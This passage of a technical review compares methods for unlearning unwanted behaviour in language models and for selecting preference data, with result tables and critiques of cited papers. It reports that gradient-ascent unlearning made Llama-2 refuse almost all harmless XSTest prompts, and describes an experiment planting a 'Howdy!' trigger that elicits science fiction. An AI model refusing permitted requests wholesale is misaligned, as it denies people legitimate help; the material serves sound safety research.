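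### The loss on Llama 2

On Llama 2, the same method reached only a third of DPO's gain in reward. All the figures are for SafeRLHF.

| Training of Llama 2 | Reward | Replies without a refusal phrase (ASR-Keyword) | Harmful answers (ASR-Answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (fine-tuned on the mixture) | −20.4 | 93.3% | 83.7% |
| Retrained without the forget set | −18.2 | 87.3% | 60.2% |
| GA with U2A | −16.0 | 74.6% | 11.2% |
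| GradDiff with U2A | −15.8 | 64.4% | 8.9% |
| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | 94.6% | 83.1% |
| PPO | −8.2 | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| DPO | −8.1 | 17.3% | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues explain that U2A, unlike PPO and DPO, never shows the model what to say. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues criticize methods for unlearning facts for the same reason, and report that negative feedback alone often leads to nonsensical or inconsistent output.

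The two attack success rates support this explanation, assuming the keyword test follows the common convention. After GA with U2A, 74.6% of Llama 2's replies had no listed refusal phrase, but only 11.2% counted as harmful answers. At least 63% of the replies therefore neither refused in the usual words nor gave the harmful answer. The low reward suggests that these replies were irrelevant or garbled rather than sensible advice, such as a suggestion to ring the neighbour. PPO on Llama 3.1 also produced many replies that did neither (at least 31%), but its average reward was −8.6 rather than −16.0.

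However, Llama 3.1 received no positive examples either, and GA with U2A improved its reward almost as much as DPO did. At least 75% of the model's replies contained a refusal phrase. The lack of positive examples alone can't explain why one model learned to refuse and the other didn't. The models must have differed in what they produced instead once the harmful answers had become unlikely.

An earlier study, *The gains do not make up for the losses* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven unlearning methods on the released Llama-2-7B-Chat, without the harmful fine-tuning or U2A. The forget set was 1,400 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. Gradient ascent, with a KL term on normal data, raised the share of outright refusals on unseen BeaverTails prompts from 66% to 96%, although the forget set contained no refusals to imitate. In the model's internal activations before unlearning,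 the prompts it refused formed a different cluster from those it answered. Gradient ascent moved the harmful prompts towards the refused cluster.

The same methods improved safety much less on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. Unlearning seems able to bring out refusals in a model that has already learned to refuse, but not to teach a model to refuse.

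Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning may have damaged the habit of refusing more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1, but their figures can't confirm this. Before unlearning, refusal phrases appeared in about 7% of Llama 2's replies and 3% of Llama 3.1's, so by this measure Llama 2 had kept slightly more of the habit. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the good result on Llama 3.1 will carry over to another model. Feng and colleagues left the Llama 2 results out of the tables in their conference summary, which makes the method look more dependable than it is.

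### Adding positive examples

If the missing guidance is the problem, adding some positive examples should help. Feng and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 and Qwen, adding 20%, 40% or 60% as many positive examples to U2A's training as PPO and DPO use. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training | Positive examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 23.4% | 14.7% |
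| DPO | 100% | 25.3% or 29.3% | 14.5% |
| GA with U2A | 0% | 24.8% | 14.0% or 15.0% |
| GA with U2A | 20% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| GA with U2A | 40% | 29.9% | 15.0% |
| GA with U2A | 60% | 30.5% | 15.1% |

On Llama 3.1, the first 20% of positive examples added almost four points, and the next 40% added about two more. This fits the idea that the model mostly needs examples of the kind of reply wanted, and that fairly few are enough. With 60% of the positive examples, U2A beats DPO by only 1.2 points if the higher of the two DPO figures is right, and by more if the lower one is.

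The results on Qwen are harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues give U2A's win rate without positive examples as 13.97% in one table and 14.97% in another. If the first figure is correct, U2A starts slightly behind PPO and DPO and overtakes them as positive examples are added. If the second is correct, it starts slightly ahead and positive examples make almost no difference. All of these differences are about one point or less, so the safest reading is that the three methods performed about equally well on Qwen. GradDiff and NPO with U2A did worse, with win rates of 11.2% and 10.6% without positive examples.

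Feng and colleagues conclude that U2A has a significant advantage once it has the same proportion of positive examples as PPO and DPO. Their runs stop at 60%, so they haven't tested this directly. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same positive examples without unlearning. Training on those examples might account for much of the gain by itself, in which case unlearning the negative examples would contribute little. The experiment also leaves out Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, the one case where the lack of positive examples seems to have done real harm.

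### How the verdict changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reached a more favourable conclusion about U2A. On Llama 2 with SafeRLHF, GA with U2A had a reward of 1.5, against −0.6 for PPO and −2.3 for DPO. These rewards come from a different reward model (Beaver-7B-v3.0), so they aren't comparable with the later ones, but the order of the methods is the reverse of that in 2026. The rates of harmful answers (ASR-Answer) may explain this reversal.

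| Training | Llama 2, 2025 | Llama 2, 2026 | Llama 3.1, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 83.7% | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| PPO | 58.7% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 3.1% |
| DPO | 56.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| GA with U2A | 53.2% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 16.2% |

In the 2025 version of Feng and colleagues' study, PPO and DPO barely worked and even made Llama 2 slightly more harmful, so U2A beat them despite lowering the rate of harmful answers by only about one percentage point. In the 2026 version, every method worked much better. PPO and DPO improved the most, performing as they normally do, and U2A's lead over them on harmful answers disappeared. The researchers changed several things between the versions, including the data split, the share of bad responses and the learning rates, so no single change explains the reversal.

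On UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1's length-controlled win rate before unlearning was 23.3% in the 2025 version and 10.6% in the 2026 version. After GA with U2A, it was 25.2% and 24.8%. The final win rates were thus almost the same, but the improvement grew from about two points to about fourteen. The forget candidates made up 12.5% of the fine-tuning data in 2025 and 56% in 2026, so fine-tuning probably harmed the later model more. The test prompts may not have been identical, but the comparison suggests that most of the fourteen points are recovery from that harm rather than further improvement.

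The 2025 version is also the only one with results on hallucination. The current version describes HaluEval as one of its datasets but has no results table for it. The older results favoured U2A. On Llama 2, the hallucination measure labelled F1, where lower is better, was 50.5 with U2A, 54.4 with DPO and 60.8 with plain gradient ascent. F1 is normally an average of precision and recall, so it can't exceed both. But for NPO on Llama 2, Feng and colleagues reported an F1 of 65.2 with a precision of 62.0 and a recall of 43.9. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the labels don't have their usual meaning, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

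### When reward and win rate disagree

On UltraFeedback, the choice of measure changes the winner. The figures are again for Llama 3.1.

| Training | Reward | Win rate, uncorrected | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with U2A | 1.1 | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| PPO | −1.3 | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO | −0.3 | 19.1% | 25.3% or 29.3% |

U2A scores 1.4 points higher than DPO on reward. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people prefer U2A's answer about 80% of the time. The win rates, which are measured against GPT-4 rather than between the two models, don't show such a large advantage. A model that beats DPO that often ought to do clearly better than DPO against GPT-4 too.

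Part of U2A's lead in reward may come from a style that the reward model scores too highly. The risk is greatest if the same reward model guides the selection and scores the finished models, because U2A then optimizes the metric used in the comparison. PPO has a similar weakness, but DPO has less of one because it trains directly on the preference pairs.

Answer length also seems to affect the comparison. U2A beats DPO by about two points without the length correction, but DPO is level or ahead with it. The correction usually raises the score of a model that writes shorter answers than the baseline, and it raises DPO's score more than U2A's. DPO's answers were therefore probably shorter, and some of U2A's uncorrected lead may come from writing longer ones. On Llama 2, U2A raised gradient ascent's win rate by 3.9 points without the correction (from 6.8% to 10.6%) and by 8.4 points with it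 (from 11.7% to 20.1%), so more than half of the larger gain depends on a statistical adjustment for length. Neither win rate corrects for other features that may influence a model acting as judge, such as a confident tone or neat formatting.

### Refusals that the tests miscount

The keyword version of the attack success rate uses a list of 29 words and phrases to detect refusals, but some of them, such as "I'm just", "I do not" and "OpenAI", are poor signs of a refusal. A reply that begins "I'm just going to explain how the lock works" would be counted as safe, while a reply that only suggests ringing the neighbour would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the listed phrases. The keyword rate is useful alongside ASR-Answer, as on Llama 2, but is weak evidence by itself.

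More seriously, none of Feng and colleagues' measures on SafeRLHF counts refusals of harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues showed that unlearning can come close to producing such a model. They used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They also measured conversational ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

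| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusals of unseen harmful prompts (BeaverTails) | Refusals of harmless prompts (XSTest) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 66.3% | 8.0% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.3% | 98.7% | 2.65 |
| NPO | 84.8% | 54.8% | 4.07 |

Gradient ascent also lowered the average success rate of ten jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 53% to 1%. This is less impressive because the model also refused nearly all the harmless XSTest prompts. The activations show the same pattern, with harmless prompts moving towards the refused cluster along with the harmful ones.

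Standard ability tests showed little of the damage. The average over the other tests, many of them multiple-choice, fell only from 51.3 to 47.9. Zhao and colleagues think that unlearning affects a model's expression more than its knowledge. They also criticise earlier work for accepting blank or irrelevant replies as safe and for using perplexity as the only check on usefulness.

U2A unlearns fewer examples than gradient ascent on a whole dataset, so models trained with it may refuse fewer harmless requests. They could also refuse just as many, since U2A unlearns the selected examples more strongly. Models trained with PPO and DPO also need to be tested for excessive refusal, because refusing too readily can bring the rate of harmful answers to zero. The UltraFeedback win rates don't show whether the safer models refuse too much, because Feng and colleagues trained separate models for the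 two datasets and did not test the ones they had made safer for general usefulness.

### Perplexity and membership inference

On UltraFeedback, adding U2A to plain gradient ascent raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 from 2.8 to 9.4, so the typical probability of a token fell from about 36% to 11%. The increase was similar with GradDiff (from 3.0 to 9.3) and NPO (from 2.7 to 10.1). Given the collapse of OPT-1.3B, a rise this large is a reason to read the model's answers closely.

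Llama 3.1 could probably still write coherently despite its higher perplexity, since its win rate against GPT-4 nearly doubled at the same time, which would be unlikely if its answers were garbled. More varied or less formulaic answers can also have higher perplexity. On Llama 2, U2A lowered perplexity from 3.5 to 2.6, but this isn't clear evidence of better writing because repetitive text also has low perplexity.

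Feng and colleagues report a separate coherence score, which measures how similar numerical representations of the prompt and the response are. For GA on Llama 3.1, it rose slightly with U2A, from 0.727 to 0.745. This mainly shows that the answers stayed on topic, since a model that repeated the question would also score well.

The remaining measure is membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Feng and colleagues use a version based on the least probable tokens in a text, on the theory that a model gives very low probability to fewer tokens in text it was trained on. They report the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and treat a higher value as a sign of better unlearning.

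In the current UltraFeedback results, every value lies between 0.519 and 0.526, including the retrained models' values. The 2025 version shows why such numbers can't measure unlearning. On SafeRLHF, the original Llama 2 had an AUC of 0.489 and the retrained one 0.487, although only the original had trained on the forget set. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the original model had unlearned slightly more than the retrained one. On HaluEval, most values were around 0.4, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the two groups of texts differed in something besides membership.

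This matters little for alignment, where the aim is better answers. But Feng and colleagues also claimed in 2025 that U2A unlearns about as well as the baselines, and these scores can't support that claim. A developer who also has to honour requests to delete personal data would need a test that at least distinguishes the original model from the retrained one.

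## Whether the choice of forget set matters

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, unlearning the examples that U2A ranked highest worked better than unlearning random ones. But U2A chooses among responses that annotators have already marked as bad. A developer may instead have only a few bad replies reported by users, plus a large corpus in which some unknown examples taught the model to reply that way. Two methods from 2026 search the corpus for those examples, and results from both suggest that careful selection improves the outcome. A 2025 study provides evidence against this, because random subsets of a forget set did about as well as the whole set.

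### Searching by gradient similarity

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, introduced RASLIK, which builds both the forget set and the retain set from a bad reply. It uses a simple kind of influence score, the cosine similarity between two gradients. The steps are:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the bad reply, and the gradient of the loss on every training example.
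2. Compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Each number is the gradient's inner product with a random vector of +1s and −1s. Then rescale the result to length 1.
3. Take the inner product of the bad reply's compressed gradient with each of the others. This estimates the cosine similarity, with a typical error of about 1/√65,536, or 0.004.
4. Put the examples with the highest similarity in the forget set and those with the lowest in the retain set.

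When given several bad replies, RASLIK averages the scores. Once the gradients are stored, searching 52,000 examples takes 42 seconds per bad reply, compared with 6,480 seconds without compression.

RASLIK's retain set is unusual because it acts partly as a second forget set. Its examples have gradients that point away from the bad reply's gradient, so ordinary training on them raises the loss on the bad reply. Some of the random answers in Yao and colleagues' mismatch loss had the same effect.

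Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset plus 5,000 planted examples, in which the prompt begins with "Howdy!" and the response is science fiction. They then tried to remove the science fiction with GradDiff, using 5,000 forget examples. The first two columns below measure how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers. The last column is a classifier's average probability that a reply to a "Howdy!" prompt is not science fiction. This probability was 0.058 before unlearning.

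| How the examples were chosen | Overlap on "Howdy!" prompts (lower is better) | Overlap on ordinary prompts (higher is better) | Not science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.569 | 0.844 | 0.040 |
| Text similarity (embeddings) | 0.236 | 0.485 | 0.633 |
| True labels, random retain set | 0.239 | 0.418 | 0.874 |
| RASLIK forget set, random retain set | 0.290 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| RASLIK for both sets | 0.272 | 0.555 | 0.911 |

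Random selection failed completely here, because only about a tenth of its forget set was science fiction. Any sensible search did much better.

### Whether noise can beat correct labels

Liu and colleagues also claim that RASLIK outperforms "oracle sampling", which draws the forget set from examples correctly labelled as science fiction. In the table, however, oracle sampling uses a random retain set. With a random retain set too, RASLIK's forget set does much worse than the oracle's on the science-fiction measure (0.466 against 0.874). RASLIK's advantage in this experiment therefore comes from its retain set, which the developer could presumably combine with a correctly labelled forget set.

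Some of the other differences are small enough to be noise. Liu and colleagues report the same comparison on Pythia-2.8B twice. In one table, the overlap on ordinary prompts (higher is better) is 0.207 with true labels and 0.166 with RASLIK. In the other, it is 0.147 with true labels and 0.174 with RASLIK. On the TOFU benchmark, GradDiff left much less overlap with the forgotten answers on Pythia when it used RASLIK rather than true labels (0.23 against 0.50), but more on OLMo (0.49 against 0.42).

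Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the random compression. With an exact cut-off, small changes in the gradients move borderline examples in and out of the forget set. They argue that noise from the compression smooths these decisions and makes the model's updates less variable. The proof doesn't seem to work. Suppose an example's similarity is normally distributed, with a mean 0.01 above the cut-off and a standard deviation of 0.01. An exact search selects it 84% of the time. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 lowers this to 82%, which makes the example's membership slightly less predictable. Compression saves time, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the selection.

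### Following a direction with few examples

RASLIK scores each example separately, so it can fill the forget set with near-copies. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) chooses examples that complement each other. It averages the gradients of 10 or 20 seed examples of the unwanted behaviour to get a forget direction. It then collects the examples most similar to that direction, four times as many as the forget set needs, and picks from them by non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure repeatedly adds the example that best matches the part of the direction the chosen examples don't yet cover, and never gives an example a negative weight.

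For instance, suppose the forget direction is (3, 2), and the pool contains two identical examples with gradient (1, 0) and one with gradient (0, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.55, so picking the two most similar examples would select both copies. Matching pursuit takes one copy with weight 3, which leaves (0, 2). The second copy can't reduce that remainder, so matching pursuit takes the third example with weight 2 and reproduces the direction exactly. If matching pursuit selects too few examples, GRACE fills the remaining places by similarity, which can add duplicates.

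For the retain set, GRACE excludes the pool and removes the forget direction from every other gradient g:

g − (g · g_f / ‖g_f‖²) g_f

Here g_f is the forget direction. GRACE sorts the results into 10 or 20 clusters and uses matching pursuit to select ten representative examples from each. This gives a varied sample of examples unrelated to the bad behaviour, whereas RASLIK selects retain examples that oppose it.

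Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 Harry Potter examples among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRACE found 82% of the hidden biosecurity questions, RASLIK 62% and text similarity 56%. On Harry Potter, text similarity found 48%, GRACE 47% and RASLIK 29%. Text similarity is therefore competitive when the unwanted material has a distinctive vocabulary.

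Selecting more of the correct examples hardly changed how well the model forgot. Including the ten seeds, GRACE's Harry Potter forget set contained 52 correct examples out of 100 and RASLIK's contained 36. After unlearning with SimNPO, their scores for forgetting all 100 were 0.95 and 0.96. Across all the unlearning methods tested, the average score never differed by more than 0.012 between ways of choosing the data.

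But that measure may be too easy to score highly on. It is one minus the harmonic mean of the answer's overlap with the original text and the probability the model gives that text. A harmonic mean is small whenever either number is small, so a model that still reproduced half of an answer's wording but gave the exact text a probability of 0.01 would score 0.98. A language model acting as judge did find differences, ranking GRACE worst of the three for leaking the forgotten answers but best for coherence. Bushipaka and colleagues play down the leakage because the forgetting scores are so similar, but similar scores are weak evidence if they can't detect leakage.

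The selection had a clearer effect on how much utility the model kept. Utility here combines three measures of how well the model answers unrelated held-out questions. An experiment with Llama 3.1 and SimNPO swapped the two methods' sets to test which set was responsible.

| Forget set | Retain set | Utility, biosecurity | Utility, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | GRACE | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RASLIK | GRACE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
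| GRACE | RASLIK | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| RASLIK | RASLIK | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Replacing GRACE's retain set lowers performance by 0.06 on both tasks, while replacing its forget set lowers it by 0.02 or 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the retain set.

### Random subsets that do as well as the whole

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a benchmark's forget set is necessary. A coreset is a small subset that can replace a whole dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B-β to unlearn hazardous biology with NPO and with representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), which trains the model to turn its internal representations of the forget set into noise. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

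| Forget set | RMU: hazardous biology | RMU: MMLU | NPO: hazardous biology | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| All of it | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| Random 5% | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| 5% with the largest gradients | 27.4 | 56.8 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| 5% the model had memorized best | 30.5 | 57.3 | 29.1 | 55.7 |

A random 5% of the forget set was enough for unlearning, and more elaborate selection methods gave little or no improvement. Results were similar for hazardous cybersecurity material and for copyrighted books and news articles. However, smaller subsets need more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the full biology set, but it needed more than 70 passes through a random 1% to match that result. This takes about 70% as many updates as one pass through the full set, so the main saving is in data collection.

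Pal and colleagues think that a few important words account for most of the effect. They had a language model extract the biosecurity keywords from each subset, and unlearning only those keywords achieved most of the effect. This fits the idea behind ATWU that much of a bad answer is harmless filler. They also suspect that the examples in these benchmarks are strongly correlated, and that the effect would shrink if they weren't.

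After further training on unrelated material, such as school mathematics, some models unlearned on small subsets recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than those unlearned on the full set. The two groups were about equally resistant to jailbreaks.

### Uniform sets and mixed pools

These results are compatible because the random selections come from different collections. Every example in a benchmark's forget set concerns the thing to be forgotten, so a random 5% does too. In the "Howdy!" experiment, random selection draws from the whole corpus, where nine in ten examples are harmless. A developer therefore has to find the right kind of example first, after which the choice among them may not matter.

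A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows roughly where the change happens. On Pythia-2.8B, they kept the size of the forget set fixed and replaced some of the science fiction with ordinary examples. These are some of the results with GradDiff:

| Science fiction in the forget set | Overlap on "Howdy!" prompts | Overlap on ordinary prompts | Not science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.084 | 0.147 | 0.995 |
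| 50% | 0.079 | 0.149 | 0.988 |
| 25% | 0.081 | 0.133 | 0.988 |
| About 10% (random selection) | 0.142 | 0.202 | 0.449 |

Liu and colleagues take experiments like these as evidence that moderate noise helps. The results look more like a coreset effect, since a quarter of the science fiction was enough and the irrelevant examples made little difference. The low overlap on ordinary prompts also indicates that all these models had lost much of their normal behaviour.

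Sampling theory suggests that a random subset should be enough when the gradients of individual examples vary little relative to their average. The first step of gradient ascent follows the average gradient of the forget set, and a random subset of 50 examples estimates that average with an error of about s/√50, where s is the spread of the individual gradients. In a uniform set, the average might have length 1 and the spread might be 0.2, which gives an error of 0.03. In a mixed set, the gradients partly cancel. If the average has length 0.1 and the spread is 1, the error is 0.14, which is larger than the average, and two random subsets could push the model in quite different directions.

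A set of negative examples for alignment is probably closer to the mixed case, because it may contain insults, burglary instructions and bad medical advice. When Feng and colleagues unlearned random groups of 32 negative responses, some groups improved alignment and others worsened it. When Pal and colleagues unlearned random 5% subsets of the biology data, the resulting accuracies typically differed by only one or two points. This comparison is loose because the two studies use different measures, and accuracy already near guessing can't vary much.

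It is also the only link to human preferences here. RASLIK's other tests remove facts about invented worlds and authors, GRACE's remove Harry Potter text and biosecurity facts, and Pal and colleagues' remove hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. The "Howdy!" experiment concerns a behaviour, but its trigger is identical in every example. A direct test would unlearn random subsets of SafeRLHF's negative responses, with more passes over the smaller subsets, and compare the results with those from U2A's selection.

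Even in a uniform forget set, examples can need different treatment if the aim is to match a retrained model. Lu, Pan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B without part of TOFU and found that the probabilities of the omitted answers still varied widely (*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, 2026). The appropriate probability for an answer depends on how well the remaining data explain it, so reducing all the probabilities equally lowers some too far.

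### The error no method can avoid

The experiments compare particular methods. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, ask how well any method could do when the aim is to correct a bias that the forget set introduced. The developer has the finished model, the whole forget set and a random sample of the remaining data. The target is the set of parameters that best fits the remaining data. A minimax analysis finds the smallest error that a method can guarantee in the worst case. For models trained with squared loss, it is, up to constant factors,

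√(p/N) + min(fδ, 1) · √(p/n)

Here p is the number of parameters, N is the number of remaining examples, and n is the number of those in the sample. f is the share of the training data to be forgotten, and δ is the distance between the parameters that best fit the forget set and those that best fit the remaining data.

The first term is the error that even full retraining would have, because the data are finite. The second is the error added by unlearning instead of retraining. It grows with the share of data to be forgotten and with how much those data differ from the rest, and it shrinks as the developer gets access to more of the remaining data.

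For example, a model might have 100 parameters, with 100,000 examples to forget, 900,000 to keep, δ = 1 and a sample of 10,000. If we ignore the constants, both terms are about 0.01, so the total error is about 0.02. Leaving the model unchanged gives an error of about 0.11, and training a new model on just the sample gives 0.1.

Xie and colleagues also give a method that reaches this limit when fδ is at most 1. It adds H⁻¹ times the total gradient of the forget set's loss to the finished model's parameters, where H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, estimated from the sample. This is the leave-one-out influence calculation applied to the whole forget set. When fδ is larger, the method needs an extra term that trains on the sample. The resulting method resembles GradDiff but also penalizes moving away from the finished model.

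The formula supports GRACE's finding that the retained data matter, but it assumes a random sample, and RASLIK's retain set is deliberately extreme, not random. The formula takes the forget set as given, so it can't be used to choose which examples to put in it. It also applies only to models with few parameters. The proof that no method can do better requires the number of parameters to be smaller than roughly the square root of the number of training examples. For the 42 million parameters that Min and colleagues trained, that would require more than 10¹⁵ examples.

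Xie and colleagues mention alignment as a reason to study the problem, but they measure error as distance from the parameters that fit the remaining data. Their limit therefore doesn't apply when a developer aligning a model wants to change it more than retraining on the remaining data would.

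## Choosing which preference pairs to train on

Unlearning starts with a finished model, but a developer can also select data earlier, by choosing which preference pairs to use for DPO. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that training on part of a preference dataset, sometimes only a twentieth of it, aligns a model better than training on all of it. The groups disagree about which pairs to keep. Some keep those with the clearest winner, others keep those that are hardest for a model to rank, and one discards both extremes.

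### Ways to score a pair

The external reward margin is the difference between the scores that a ready-made reward model gives the two responses:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

A large positive margin means that the reward model strongly agrees with the annotator. A negative one means that it prefers the rejected response.

The implicit reward gap, g, is the margin m from the DPO loss, computed with a model already trained with DPO and that model's reference, so it needs no separate reward model. The DPO-trained model need not be the one the developer wants to align. A positive gap means that DPO raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

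Gao and colleagues use validation loss. They train a model with DPO on half of the dataset and compute its DPO loss on each pair in the other half:

validation loss = −log σ(g)

They do this for three random splits, which gives six models, and average the three losses that each pair receives. The loss is a proxy for the training step after which a model reliably ranks an unseen pair correctly, because that step takes more compute to measure. Across 40 runs, four models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, and this order had a correlation of more than 0.92 with validation loss.

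Validation loss depends only on the implicit gap. A gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, a gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. Apart from the averaging, sorting pairs by increasing loss gives the same order as sorting them by decreasing gap.

An influence score uses gradients instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, compute

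influence of pair i = ∇L_val · ∇ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the DPO loss on the pair and L_val is the average DPO loss on a validation set. They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, and a high score marks a pair that should help.

The last score needs no preference training at all. The reference margin compares how probable the untrained model finds the two responses, averaged per token:

Δp = (1/|y_w|) log π_ref(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π_ref(y_l|x)

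The reference margin measures the model's preference between the two responses before DPO training, and the implicit gap measures how far DPO has shifted that preference. A pair can therefore have a large reference margin and an implicit gap of zero.

### Five rules for choosing pairs

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs with the largest margins because label noise shrinks the reward differences a model learns. Suppose people prefer one kind of response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.9, but annotators flip one label in five. The dataset then shows a preference of only 77%, and a model fitted to it learns a difference of 1.2. Noise affects pairs with large margins less, because an error has to be larger than the margin to reverse the label.

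Deng and colleagues found that external margins and implicit gaps were only weakly correlated, so their method, BeeS, uses both. It converts each score into a probability p according to its position between a lower and an upper limit, and then combines the two:

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

A pair needs support from both scores to rank near the top, since two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5.

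Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss and trains on them from easy to hard. They argue that the remaining pairs exceed the model's capacity.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. DPO gives a pair less weight as its gap grows, so they expect pairs with small gaps to teach the model most. But they measure the gap with a different model from the one they train. When DPO begins, the model in training is identical to its reference, so every pair has a gap of zero and gets equal weight. The argument therefore works only if pairs with small gaps under the scoring model also keep small gaps as the new model trains.

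They also call negative gaps undesirable and justify choosing gaps close to zero, but their rule sorts by signed value, so the most negative gaps come first.

Zhang and colleagues keep pairs with medium influence and call the score truncated influence because the rule excludes both extremes. They based the rule on an experiment in which they trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, sorted those pairs into three equal groups by influence, and continued training on one group at a time. With the low-influence group, the loss on 300 test pairs rose. With the high-influence group, the loss fell and then rose while the average margin kept growing, which suggests that the model was becoming more certain about some pairs and getting worse on others. Only the middle group steadily improved both loss and margin. However, the models had already trained on all these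 pairs, so some of the overfitting may come from repetition.

Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues therefore use two scores that are faster to compute: the implicit gap and the fall in a pair's loss when the model trains on the validation set. Their rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs in the middle range of both scores.

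The fifth rule has a different aim. Preference training often makes a model worse at tasks such as mathematics and following precise instructions, a loss known as the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, try to avoid it with BALIGN, which gives each pair a risk score and keeps the pairs with the lowest. The score adds three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

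risk = reference margin risk + length risk + λ · similarity risk

The reference margin risk grows as Δp moves away from zero in either direction. If the model already prefers the chosen response, training changes its parameters but teaches it little. If it strongly prefers the rejected response, reversing that preference requires a large change to the parameters. For Llama 3.1, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size.

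Length matters because the DPO margin sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the margin before multiplying by β is 6 − 2 = 4, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. The similarity risk measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with a sample of general tasks, giving rare words more weight. Kim and colleagues expect pairs with more overlap to interfere more with what the model already knows.

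### Four pairs under every rule

Suppose a developer has four pairs and can keep two. In pair A, the chosen response explains how to boil an egg and the rejected one insults the user. In pair B, the chosen response is a long, thorough household budget and the rejected one is short but adequate. In pair C, the chosen response is a correct proof and the rejected one is nearly identical but contains a mistake. Pair D is the mislabelled pair about the neighbour's house, with the break-in guide as the chosen response. The scores below are invented.

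| Pair | External margin | Implicit gap | Influence | Reference margin | Extra tokens in chosen response | Similarity to general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: boiled egg | 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.10 |
| B: budget | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.12 |
| C: proof | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| D: break-in | −4 | −2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 60 | 0.05 |

For BeeS, the limits are −6 and 6 for the external margin and −4 and 4 for the implicit gap. BALIGN uses its settings for Llama 3.1, including λ = 1.

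| Rule | A | B | C | D | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS (highest probability) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.06 | A and B |
| Selective DPO (lowest validation loss) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 2.13 | A and B |
| Small-gap rule (lowest gap) | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | −2 | C and D |
| Truncated influence (middle scores) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | B and C |
| BALIGN (lowest risk) | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.26 | C and D |

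No pair passes every rule, because Selective DPO and the small-gap rule sort the four pairs by the same number in opposite directions and each keeps half. The small-gap rule picks the break-in guide first because the scoring model's scores contradict its label most strongly. BALIGN doesn't test whether the label is right. It also keeps the guide, but because the two responses have similar lengths and the untrained model only slightly favors one of them.

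### Results on UltraFeedback

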